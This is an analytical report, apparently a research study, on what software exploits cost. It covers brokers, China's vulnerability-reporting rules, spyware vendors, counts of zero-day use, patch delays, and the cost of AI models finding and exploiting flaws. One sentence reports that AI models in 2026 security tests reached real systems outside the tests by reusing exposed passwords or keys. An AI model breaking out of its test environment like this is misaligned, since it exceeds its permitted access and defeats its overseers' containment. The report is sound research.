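DeSombre Bernsen's evidence comes largely from interviews with about thirty officials, researchers and company founders, many of them anonymous. Several of those interviewed sell exploits to the government, or used to, so they have reason to favour larger budgets and simpler contracts. The tenfold mark-up is one former official's example rather than an average. Still, sellers and officials both complained about intermediaries, though their interests differ on most other points.

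### Finding flaws in-house

An agency that employs its own researchers avoids the mark-up but pays them whether or not they find anything. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said a zero-day exploit against a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time research and engineering. In the early 2000s it took days or weeks.

Pesoli and colleagues assume that a security expert earns $100 to $250 an hour, which gives a rough production cost for those months. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, or $100,000 to $250,000. Eighteen months is $300,000 to $750,000. Failed projects raise the average, and a chain needs several exploits. But even $750,000 is no more than the final customer might pay for the $100,000 flaw in the former official's example, so in-house research can be cheaper for an agency that can recruit the researchers.

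Skilled exploit researchers are hard to recruit. DeSombre Bernsen's sources estimate that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, but that only a few hundred do so consistently. New graduates need at least another year of training before they can produce anything useful, and most researchers leave the profession within a decade. She says intelligence services increasingly rely on private suppliers partly because their own staff is shrinking. The CIA's collection of iOS exploits, four of which it had bought, shows that a well-funded agency will develop some exploits itself while buying others.

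A large government can bear the risk of failure better than a small firm can. Exploit companies often depend on one or two big sales a year, and a single failed exploit can bankrupt a small company. A government agency can keep paying its researchers through eighteen months without results.

Some states also steal research. North Korea has repeatedly targeted vulnerability researchers around the world since 2022 to take their tools and exploits. Charrier and colleagues attribute a 2025 espionage campaign to hackers linked to China. The campaign targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents. The hackers could use this material to look for new flaws in the companies' products, but they would still have to do all the work of finding flaws and building exploits. Stealing a finished exploit avoids nearly all of that work.

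### China's reporting rules

In July 2021 three Chinese authorities issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. Companies doing business in China, including foreign ones, must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, another Atlantic Council study, conclude that the rule also seems to cover flaws a company finds in other firms' software. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists the 48-hour deadline as still in force.

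The rules also bar researchers from publishing details of a flaw before a patch exists, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and from publishing code that demonstrates how to exploit it. Since few companies can write and release a patch in two days, the ministry will usually know about a flaw while it is still a zero-day.

The ministry passes the reports to the national police and to CNCERT/CC, China's incident-response centre. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners receive early information so they can protect their customers. According to Cary and Del Rosso, those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (China's civilian intelligence service) and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

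Under an older arrangement, the Ministry of State Security also gets flaws directly from private-sector partners, which must contribute to a separate database it runs. The number of partners grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso found that these firms employed at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and supplied at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 were critical. Those minimums work out to fewer than two flaws a year per researcher, and about one critical flaw a year for every eight researchers.

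This mainly saves the state the cost of finding flaws. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, contrasts China's system with the millions of dollars and thousands of working hours that intelligence agencies elsewhere spend on the search. If the Chinese state employed 1,190 researchers itself, at an assumed salary of $50,000 each, it would pay about $60 million a year, more than twice the NSA's 2013 budget for buying flaws. The real saving is probably smaller, because these researchers also do work unrelated to the ministry, and many of the flaws they report may be useless for espionage.

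The state must still turn a report into a working exploit, which can take months. The authorities encourage companies to include demonstration code, which shortens the work. Private firms could do the rest. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the national police receive the entries to the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, and have passed incomplete exploits to private firms to finish.

It is less certain how often flaws reported under the 2021 rules end up in attacks. The Record treats this as routine. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) likewise describes a steady supply of flaws for the security services to exploit. Cary and Del Rosso show only that agencies which carry out attacks can get access to the reports. The most direct evidence of use concerns the Ministry of State Security's older database. In 2017 the security company Recorded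 Future found signs that the ministry was delaying publication of serious flaws so that its hackers could use them.

The number of attacks is also inconclusive. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause. Google has since attributed to Chinese groups 12 zero-days used in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025. A steady new supply might have produced a steadier rise, but the counts include only detected attacks.

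Companies have little choice but to comply. The law firm Han Kun lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000, for organisations that collect flaws and refuse to correct breaches of the rules. A good exploit is worth many times that, so the fines alone wouldn't deter a company from selling one. The government's informal power matters more. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, and reported it to the Apache Foundation, which maintains the software, instead of to Chinese regulators. The regulators then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months.

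The system gives Chinese defenders less warning of flaws in the software they use. CNCERT/CC's public database published fewer flaws after the rules took effect, and its reports on industrial control systems, the software that runs factories and power plants, almost stopped in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think CNCERT/CC was waiting for patches before publishing.

China also gets more use out of each exploit. American agencies try hard to avoid detection and retire tools once someone notices them, while Chinese agencies care more about results. According to DeSombre Bernsen, elite Chinese teams use a zero-day first, and other groups receive it once it has been discovered. In early January 2021, a Chinese group began exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using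 it before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day. This spread the cost of one discovery over many teams, the last of which used the flaw when secrecy no longer mattered.

Hacking labour is also cheap in China. Researchers who study the country told DeSombre Bernsen that the government underpays its contractors and uses its position as the main buyer to keep prices low. Even city police bureaus can afford to hire hackers. The contractor i-Soon listed more than 56 clients, many of them provincial and municipal police. It sold hacking services and also stolen data, which a customer can buy without having an exploit or the staff to operate one.

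### How spyware companies spread the cost

A police force without its own hackers can pay a commercial spyware vendor for everything it needs to hack phones. The vendor supplies the exploits, the software that collects data from the victim's phone and the system for controlling that software. It also promises to keep the product working for a set period, so the customer doesn't bear the risk that a patch will make a purchased exploit worthless. The business can be very profitable, and NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, was worth $1 billion at its peak.

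The economics depend on how many customers share a chain and how long it lasts. If a chain costs C dollars, works for T months and serves N customers, then

annual exploit cost per customer = 12C ÷ (T × N).

Suppose a hypothetical spyware vendor has twenty customers and pays $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain. If the chain lasts a year, each customer's share is $350,000. If each chain is exposed after three months, the vendor needs four a year, and each customer's share rises to $1.4 million. An agency that bought the chains for its own use would pay $7 million a year in the first case and $28 million in the second. These figures exclude the vendor's spending on software, support staff and sales.

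Adding customers reduces the cost per customer only if the chain survives the extra use. Each new customer brings more targets, any of whom might notice something odd and take the phone to an expert. If the vendor doubles its customers to forty and the chain then lasts six months instead of twelve, each customer's share is still $350,000 a year. A vendor therefore has reason to limit how often customers use its most valuable exploits. It can also reduce the loss from exposure by replacing only the link that a patch breaks, if the rest of the chain still works.

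Large technology companies try to make exploits stop working sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, investigates zero-days found in use and reports them to the software's maker, which normally has 90 days to fix the flaw before Google publishes the details. This work also disrupted friendly governments in 2020 and 2021, when Google's researchers exposed flaws that Western agencies were using in counter-terrorism operations.

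Spyware vendors have adapted to losing exploits and to political pressure. Charrier and colleagues describe Intellexa as a prolific buyer and user of zero-days. They report that it changed its tools and methods and still delivers "extremely capable spyware" to customers who pay well. Some attackers have also found cheaper exploits that obtain less. Charrier and colleagues analysed an attack on Samsung phones in which a single flaw gave access to all the photos and videos on the device. The attackers did not need a long chain of exploits because they did not need control of the whole phone. Mark Dowd expected buyers to settle for less access in this way.

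Lawsuits can also add to a spyware company's costs. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its service to deliver Pegasus. A US court held NSO liable under the main US anti-hacking law, although the company was probably acting for government customers, and NSO had to pay heavily, according to DeSombre Bernsen. The case also forced an explanation of how the exploits worked, which worries other sellers and the officials who buy from them. A 2023 US executive order further limits the market by barring federal agencies from using spyware that poses significant security risks or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments. In the formula above, each customer a vendor loses raises the cost for the rest.

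### Who used the zero-days of 2025

Google's annual count is the broadest public record of who uses these exploits. Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, up from 78 for 2024 but below the record 100 for 2023. Its analysts combine their own investigations with outside reports that they consider reliable but cannot always confirm, and they revise old totals when new evidence appears.

Their published text gives these figures for the groups responsible:

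| Users | Zero-days in 2025 | Comparison with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | More than traditional state espionage groups, so at least 11 | First time ahead of state groups |
| Espionage groups linked to China | At least 10 | 5 in 2024, 12 in 2023 |
| Groups linked to North Korea | None | 5 in 2024 |
| Criminals, confirmed or likely | 9 | 5 in 2024, 10 in 2023 |

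The minimum figures for spyware vendors, China and criminals add up to only 30. Google could not identify who used many of the other zero-days, so the table can't show each group's share of all zero-day attacks.

The vendors' lead over state groups is also less clear than it looks. Most customers of spyware vendors are governments, so the two categories largely separate states that rent exploits from states that have their own hacking teams. Counting individual flaws also raises the vendors' total relative to that of state groups, because a chain of three flaws used to break into a phone counts as three zero-days, whereas a single flaw may be enough to break into a firewall. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the rise in mobile zero-days, from nine to 15, to longer chains and to researchers recovering more complete ones.

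The count probably misses more attacks on edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, than on ordinary computers, because most edge devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders. Google found 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 and considers that an underestimate. Slightly more than half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security products. If the missing cases follow the same pattern, states may well have used more zero-days than spyware vendors after all. But the vendors are also getting better at hiding, and nobody knows which group escapes detection more often.

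Criminals used fewer zero-days, but they could earn money from each one many times. An exploit too expensive for a single extortion can pay for itself when it works against every customer of a popular program. A group using the extortion brand CL0P exploited flaws in Oracle's business software from August 2025 or earlier, weeks before a patch was available, and then sent threatening emails to executives at numerous organisations. Hackers linked to the same brand had also used zero-days in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

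### What each kind of attacker could afford

RAND sorts attackers into five levels, with budgets from $1,000 to $1 billion for one operation. The following table divides Crowdfense's advertised prices by the budgets of the three richest levels to show what each could buy.

| Product and advertised price | Crime syndicate ($1 million) | Leading state group, standard operation ($10 million) | Most capable states, top priority ($1 billion) |
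|---|---|---|---|
| Small-office router, $50,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Cisco or Fortinet device, $100,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Microsoft Exchange, $250,000 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Chrome on a desktop, full chain, $1.5 million | 150% | 15% | 0.15% |
| iPhone, one-click chain through Safari, $2.5–3.5 million | 250–350% | 25–35% | 0.25–0.35% |
| iPhone, zero-click chain, $5–7 million | 500–700% | 50–70% | 0.5–0.7% |

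A crime syndicate can afford any of the single exploits for network devices and servers but none of the full chains. A leading state group can afford everything in the table, though a zero-click iPhone chain would use most of the budget for a standard operation. The price hardly matters to the most capable states when the target is important enough.

The table understates what exploits cost buyers, because Crowdfense's figures are what the broker pays researchers, and it charges its customers more. If it charged only twice what it paid, a zero-click iPhone chain would cost $10 million to $14 million, at least the whole budget of a standard state operation. With the mark-up in the former official's example, the $100,000 firewall exploit would cost between $750,000 and $1 million, leaving a syndicate with little or nothing for the rest of its operation.

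The budgets also have to cover wages. RAND's leading state group has 100 people working for a year on $10 million, or $100,000 per person. Buying an exploit chain for $5 million to $7 million would use up the money for 50 to 70 of them. But if a $7 million chain stays secret long enough to be used in twenty operations, it costs $350,000 per operation, or 3.5% of the budget.

States that find their own flaws, or receive them through compulsory reports, may pay no purchase price. A Chinese team that gets a firewall flaw from a government database still needs people to build and operate the exploit, but it avoids the $100,000 in the table. Spyware customers can also get access to an expensive chain by paying a share of its cost.

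The two lowest levels cannot buy anything on Crowdfense's list, because the cheapest exploit in the table costs five times an opportunistic professional's $10,000 budget and fifty times an amateur's $1,000. Prices on criminal forums typically started above $5,000, so the professional could perhaps buy a zero-day there, but the amateur could not. The professional would spend more than half the budget on a product that might not work.

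## Known unpatched flaws and other cheap ways in

Attackers who can't afford a zero-day still break into organisations every day. They exploit published flaws that the victim hasn't patched, use stolen passwords, or phone staff and trick them into giving access. Investigators trace about a third of intrusions to an exploited software flaw, and only some of those flaws are zero-days.

### How intrusions begin

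Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, based *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of investigations it carried out in 2025. Its clients are organisations that hire specialists after an attack, so small firms are probably rare in the data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has a broader sample of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Its sources include police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers.

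| How the intrusion began | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 32% | 31% |
| Voice phishing, or a live conversation under a false pretext | 11% | 6% |
| Other phishing | 6% (email) | 16% |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 9% | 13% |
| Access gained through an earlier intruder | 10% | Not given |
| Compromised or malicious website | 8% | Not given |
| Insider | 6% | Excluded |
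| Break-in at a supplier or other third party | 5% | Counted separately |
| Other | 13% | Not given |

Mandiant's percentages cover only cases where it could identify the starting point. Verizon's percentages exclude breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access.

Verizon's figure for breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year. Some of that rise may come from Verizon now collecting more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, in which a single flaw can produce hundreds of victims. Its figure for stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but would have fallen only to 16% if Verizon had not begun counting false pretexts as a separate starting point. Attackers also use stolen credentials after they are inside, and Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches.

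Neither company gives the share of intrusions that began with a zero-day. Mandiant's 32% is the upper limit for the cases it could trace, because that figure includes exploits of both old and new flaws. If a quarter of those exploits were zero-days, they would account for 8% of the intrusions, and if half were, 16%.

The share among all intrusions could be higher, since a skilled attacker with a zero-day is harder to catch and trace. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Google's summary of the findings, describes spies who hid on network devices for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete activity logs after 90 days, so they can no longer tell how such intruders got in when they discover them.

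Attackers use exploits much less often to break into cloud services. Exploits accounted for 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, according to SecurityWeek, compared with 23% for voice phishing and 16% for stolen credentials. Cloud providers usually patch their own software, so the customer's staff and passwords are easier targets.

Voice phishing takes labour but no exploit. In one series of attacks, callers posed as employees and asked the help desk to reset a password. Verizon found that in companies' own phishing tests, the typical success rate was 40% higher by voice and text message than by email, though it had only 35 such campaigns to compare.

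Criminals can also buy access from somebody who has already broken in. Of Mandiant's ransomware cases, 30% began with access gained by an earlier intruder, twice the share of the year before. The median time between the first break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A buyer needs some money or a partner willing to share the proceeds, but not an exploit.

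### A zero-day for one attacker, a known flaw for the next

*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the exploit-tracking company VulnCheck, counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks emerged in the first half of 2026. Each flaw is counted once, however many victims it has, so the total does not measure the number of intrusions.

| Time from publication of the flaw to first known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
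|---|---|---|
| Exploited before publication or on the same day | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

About 30% of these flaws had been public for over a year before anyone reported an attack that used them. The median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Some attacks will have started earlier than the evidence shows, so the true delays are shorter. A third of the flaws were in website software, mostly WordPress plugins, so the sample differs from the corporate break-ins that Mandiant investigates.

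A figure like the 23.4% describes only the earliest known attack on each flaw, though people often read it as the share of attacks that need a zero-day. The first attacker had to find the flaw or buy knowledge of it, but everyone who attacked after publication could use public information. Some of the same-day attackers may also have learned of the flaw from the announcement.

Google's Mandiant reports that at least four groups probably used a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, as a zero-day in early 2025. SAP released a patch in April, and six more groups then used the flaw against organisations that had not installed it. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before its July 2025 patches, and three more used it afterwards. In both cases, 60% of the groups that Google identified started using the flaw after a patch was released.

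Those two flaws and one in Oracle's business software were the most frequently exploited in Mandiant's investigations. Mandiant calls all three zero-days, which is accurate for the first attackers who used them. But an organisation that a later group attacked through the SAP flaw could have prevented the break-in by installing the patch.

Averages can mislead in the same way. Kutscher reports an estimated mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, or seven days before the patch. If attackers used one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the mean would be minus 7.3 days, even though nine of the ten flaws were already public when attacks on them began.

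Nobody has to discover a known flaw or pay to learn about it, but someone still has to write a working exploit unless a researcher or another attacker has published one.

### Why published flaws keep working

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, which organisations have good reason to patch first. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations patched the catalogued flaws on their systems. In 2025 they completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before. They fixed another 58% on some of the affected machines and did not fix the remaining 16% on any.

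The median time to fix a catalogued flaw throughout an organisation rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon starts counting when a scan detects the flaw, so the full patch gap can be longer. Devices that the organisation has forgotten and never scans don't appear in the figures.

A larger set of scans covers 527 million cases from 2025, each a catalogued flaw on a particular system. After 28 days, 35% were still open, compared with 27% the year before. Verizon expects about 9%, or 47 million cases, to stay open indefinitely.

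A heavier workload explains much of the decline. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Those searches therefore can't be the cause, but they are likely to add to the workload.

An organisation can patch most of its flaws and still be easy to enter, because an attacker needs only one opening. If each of 16 flaws had an independent 9% chance of staying unpatched somewhere in an organisation, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.91¹⁶, or 78%. The actual figure will differ, because unpatched flaws cluster in badly run organisations and many are useless to an outsider.

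Even good organisations take more than a week to patch most catalogued flaws. In every year that Verizon studied, 60% to 70% were still open a week after detection, regardless of the organisation's workload or experience. Attackers who can quickly turn a patch into an exploit, as AI systems increasingly can, therefore have plenty of targets in the first week.

Some owners delay updates on purpose. A hospital that exchanges documents through Parcel day and night can't simply switch it off for an update, and may want to test the new version first in case it breaks something else. Updating software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine can also interrupt all of them. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) ranks this virtualisation software among the worst categories for unpatched systems, along with programming tools and software for managing computers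 remotely. Tenable, which supplied data to Verizon, found that more than half of the affected systems in nearly every category remained unpatched.

Unsupported devices are a more lasting problem. When the maker of a router or firewall stops supporting a model, it usually stops writing patches too, so a newly published flaw stays open until the owner replaces the device. This risk led CISA to issue a directive on unsupported edge devices in the first half of 2026. An attacker who finds one of these devices in front of a valuable network doesn't need the $50,000 to $100,000 exploits on Crowdfense's list.

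Attackers take advantage of all these delays. Of the 1,526 flaws in CISA's catalogue in February 2026, Verizon could detect attacks on 991 during the previous twelve months. Nearly half of those were attacked almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days. Four-fifths of the constantly attacked flaws dated from before 2024, so their victims had about two years to install a fix.

### The attacker who avoids unnecessary work

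Luca Allodi, who studied the Russian-language exploit forum, developed an economic explanation for this behaviour with Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021). Their model starts from the large fixed cost of developing an exploit. An attacker who already has a working tool gains little from a new one while the old one still reaches enough victims. Security advice often assumes instead that attackers will exploit every flaw they can.

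In a simplified version of their argument, a new exploit is worth developing when

N × g × (s_new − s_old) > C,

where N is the number of systems the attacker can reach, g the average gain from each one, s_new and s_old the shares that the new and old exploits can break into, and C the cost of developing the new exploit.

Suppose a criminal can reach 10,000 systems and earns an average of $20 from each one he breaks into. His old exploit works on 35% of them, and a new one would work on 90%. The new exploit would bring in an extra $110,000, so he won't spend $150,000 to develop it. Once patching has reduced the old exploit's share to 10%, the new one would bring in an extra $160,000, and he would profit from developing it. Slow patching therefore keeps the old exploit useful for longer and delays the development of a new one.

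In the full, dynamic model, the attacker chooses when to replace a tool as its value declines. The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one flaw for each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. The researchers found that these predictions matched the security company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers.

VulnCheck's figures also fit the model. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number newly known to be exploited grew by only 10%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in earlier years. Evidently, a shortage of published flaws was not holding attackers back. Alternatively, exploitation may be lagging, since many flaws come under attack months or years after publication.

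Attackers eventually abandon old tools. Verizon and a research partner examined about 1,000 flaws over six years and estimated the chance that a flaw would be attacked again within the next 30 days. That chance roughly halved once a flaw had gone 30 days without an attack, again at 90 days, and again at about nine months. Verizon's explanation is that attackers can develop and maintain only a limited number of exploits at a time, but it adds that AI tools could overturn this assumption by making the work easier.

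The model applies best to criminals who will take any victim. An attacker who needs one ministry's files gains nothing from an exploit that works on 35% of the world's systems if that ministry has installed the patch.

### States also use old flaws

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking division, told a security conference that people overestimate how much states depend on zero-days. He said that persistence and focus will get an intruder into most large networks without one, and that other routes are easier, less risky and often more productive. Joyce was urging defenders to fix ordinary weaknesses, and he had reason to draw attention away from the NSA's secret tools. The agency had been buying flaws three years earlier, so it clearly thought some were worth paying for. But his description could still be accurate if the agency saves its zero-days for the targets that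 require them.

Chinese espionage groups behaved this way in the SAP attacks of 2025. Mandiant suspects that several of the six groups that arrived after the April patch were Chinese spies. They installed backdoors in the victims' networks and explored what was there. The flaw might have been expensive while it was secret, since Crowdfense offers $250,000 for an exploit of Microsoft's Exchange server, but after April the groups only needed to find victims who hadn't installed the patch.

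A state that uses a published flaw loses nothing if investigators discover the attack, whereas exposing a zero-day can ruin it for every other operation. A widely used flaw also gives investigators fewer clues about who was responsible.

### Second-hand iPhone exploits

Even an advanced phone exploit can pass to people who had no part in developing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group documented two examples in March 2026, in *Coruna* (2026) and *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that form five full chains against iPhones. DarkSword is a single chain that uses six flaws. Both attack a phone when its owner visits a web page. The dates below are for the first use that Google observed or traced.

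| Kit | First known use | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna | February 2025 | Customer of a surveillance company | A few selected people |
| Coruna | Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian espionage group | Visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| Coruna | Late 2025 | Criminal group operating from China | Visitors to fake financial websites |
| DarkSword | Early November 2025 | Group of unknown allegiance | People in Saudi Arabia |
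| DarkSword | Late November 2025 | Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense and its customers | People in Turkey, later Malaysia |
| DarkSword | December 2025 | The Russian group that had used Coruna | Visitors to Ukrainian websites |

The surveillance company's customer is Coruna's first known user, but others may have used the kit earlier. The security company iVerify noticed similarities between Coruna and tools from groups affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two of Coruna's exploits target flaws that another spying campaign had used as zero-days by 2023. Neither fact proves who wrote the kit, because different teams can copy a technique or find the same flaw.

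Apple had patched all the flaws that the Coruna kit exploits by the time Google found it, so they were no longer zero-days, as Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) explains. Criminals used the kit to steal cryptocurrency from visitors to their websites. It works only on iOS versions up to 17.2.1, which Apple released in December 2023, so the victims' phones were about two years out of date. Such an old kit would be unreliable for a spy who needs one particular person's messages, but a thief can ignore visitors whose phones are up to date.

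DarkSword spread while it was much newer. Google reported its flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had patched all of them by iOS 26.3. The Russian group's version didn't work on iOS 18.7, although the versions Google had seen in use a few weeks earlier did, so the group may have received an older copy.

Nobody has shown publicly whether the later users paid. Google says it is unclear how Coruna spread, but sees signs of an active market in second-hand zero-day exploits. Theft, a gift from an ally and copying are also possible. Google recovered the complete Coruna kit from the criminals' websites, so an outsider can get such a kit without buying it. There is no better evidence of payment for DarkSword. PARS Defense's customers presumably paid for its surveillance service, but that doesn't show what PARS Defense paid for the exploits, if anything.

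If money did change hands, the old kit probably sold for far less than a new chain. In early 2026, Crowdfense was offering $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a new iPhone chain that starts in Safari, and a buyer paying that much expects it to work on current phones. The criminals still had other expenses, because they ran many fake websites and used software that could steal from cryptocurrency apps.

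### Where the cheap routes fail

Coruna doesn't work against the latest version of iOS, and it stops if the owner has turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that disables some features to make attacks harder. An attacker who wants complete and unnoticed control of an up-to-date phone will usually need a new exploit chain. Sometimes less access is enough, and the attacker can, for example, trick the owner into revealing a password or break into the phone of someone the owner writes to. Neither method gives the attacker access to both the microphone and the location of the owner's phone.

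An organisation is harder to secure completely than a phone because it has many devices, employees and suppliers. It can replace unsupported equipment, patch internet-facing systems quickly and train its help desk to resist deceptive callers, and still lose data through a supplier. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's sample. An attacker might need a zero-day to get into a well-run organisation with few outside connections.

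So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks cheaper. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, partly because attackers could use cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was "new or novel", and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

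Verizon's earlier data show a similar pattern. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved a technique with no more than one known example in existing malware. AI models have also used simple methods without a criminal directing them. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

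The NCSC's finding covers attacks that organisations had noticed and reported by late November, most of which would have been against poorly defended systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a week later the agency described how two AI models had solved the most difficult practice network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours.

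## What it costs an AI system to find and exploit a flaw

In tests published in 2026, AI systems found unknown flaws in well-tested software for a few hundred dollars each and turned known flaws into working exploits for about $50 to $2,300 each. Nearly all of that money went on model fees, which providers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The figures leave out most of the human work. The tests also gave the models very different amounts of help, so a cheaper result may be a smaller achievement.

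### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for unreported flaws, following a procedure described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In each run, the model worked in a container cut off from the internet, with a copy of one program and its source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the team assigned different runs to different parts of the program. Another run of the model then checked each report and filtered out trivial ones.

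A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine over the network, though not steal data from it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that handles video for many large services, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

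The run that found the OpenBSD crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed, so anyone looking for such a flaw has to pay for the failures as well. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, and the runs are in random order, a searcher who stops after spending $2,000 has about a 10% chance of having found it.

The $20,000 also bought dozens of other findings, so it is not the cost of the crash alone. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives model fees of $417 to $833 per finding. Some findings may be duplicates or harmless, in which case each useful one cost more.

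Few crashes lead to control of a program. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades and a handful of more serious ones. Ten more, or about one in 60 of all the crashes, gave it full control over what the program did next. Claude Opus 4.6, the older Anthropic model, never gained full control.

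Mythos Preview did much better when it started with a flaw that Anthropic had already found. Opus 4.6's earlier attempts had produced two crude Firefox exploits for about $4,000, or $2,000 each, according to Pesoli and colleagues. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Even if that experiment cost ten times as much, each exploit would have cost only about $220. Many of the 181 probably attacked the same few flaws, so an attacker would not have had 181 different tools.

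### From a patch to control of Windows

In Anthropic's June 2026 study, Xiao and colleagues gave each model what an attacker would have on the day Microsoft released a patch, including the old and new versions of the program and Microsoft's short public description of the flaw. The source code of Windows is secret, so the models had to work from the compiled program. Each model had three attempts at each of 21 flaws.

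Mythos Preview produced 18 crashes within six hours for about $2,200 in fees, or roughly $35 per attempt and $122 per flaw triggered. Its eight full exploit chains cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws and came close to an exploit several times, but only Mythos Preview completed any exploits.

The number of attempts it takes to trigger a flaw varies widely. In the Firefox part of the study, Xiao and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 50 times on each of 18 patches. It triggered seven of the flaws every time, so an attacker could expect to pay for only one attempt for each. Some of the others took many attempts.

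Human judgements of difficulty were a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group.

About $2,000 can buy very different exploits. The Windows exploits gave complete control of a current system, but only to someone who already had an account on it. Opus 4.6's crude Firefox exploits cost about the same and worked only with security features removed. In *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*, Paganini (2026) reports that the same model produced a working Chrome exploit using 1,765 requests and 2.3 billion tokens.

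### Tests on known flaws

Benchmarks compare models more fairly because every model faces the same flaws under the same limits. For *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 344 real flaws in the core of Linux and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. They told each AI agent which source files to read and what type of flaw to look for. The agent then had 90 minutes to produce an input that triggered the flaw.

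OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, solving 201 of the 344 cases (58%) at $19.23 per solved case. It used more than twice as many tokens on the cases it failed as on those it solved. Opus 4.6 cost $71.58 per solved case and often ran out of time. The open-weight models were cheap to run but solved few cases. One of them, GLM-5, solved 13, and each of its successes against Chrome's engine cost more than $450.

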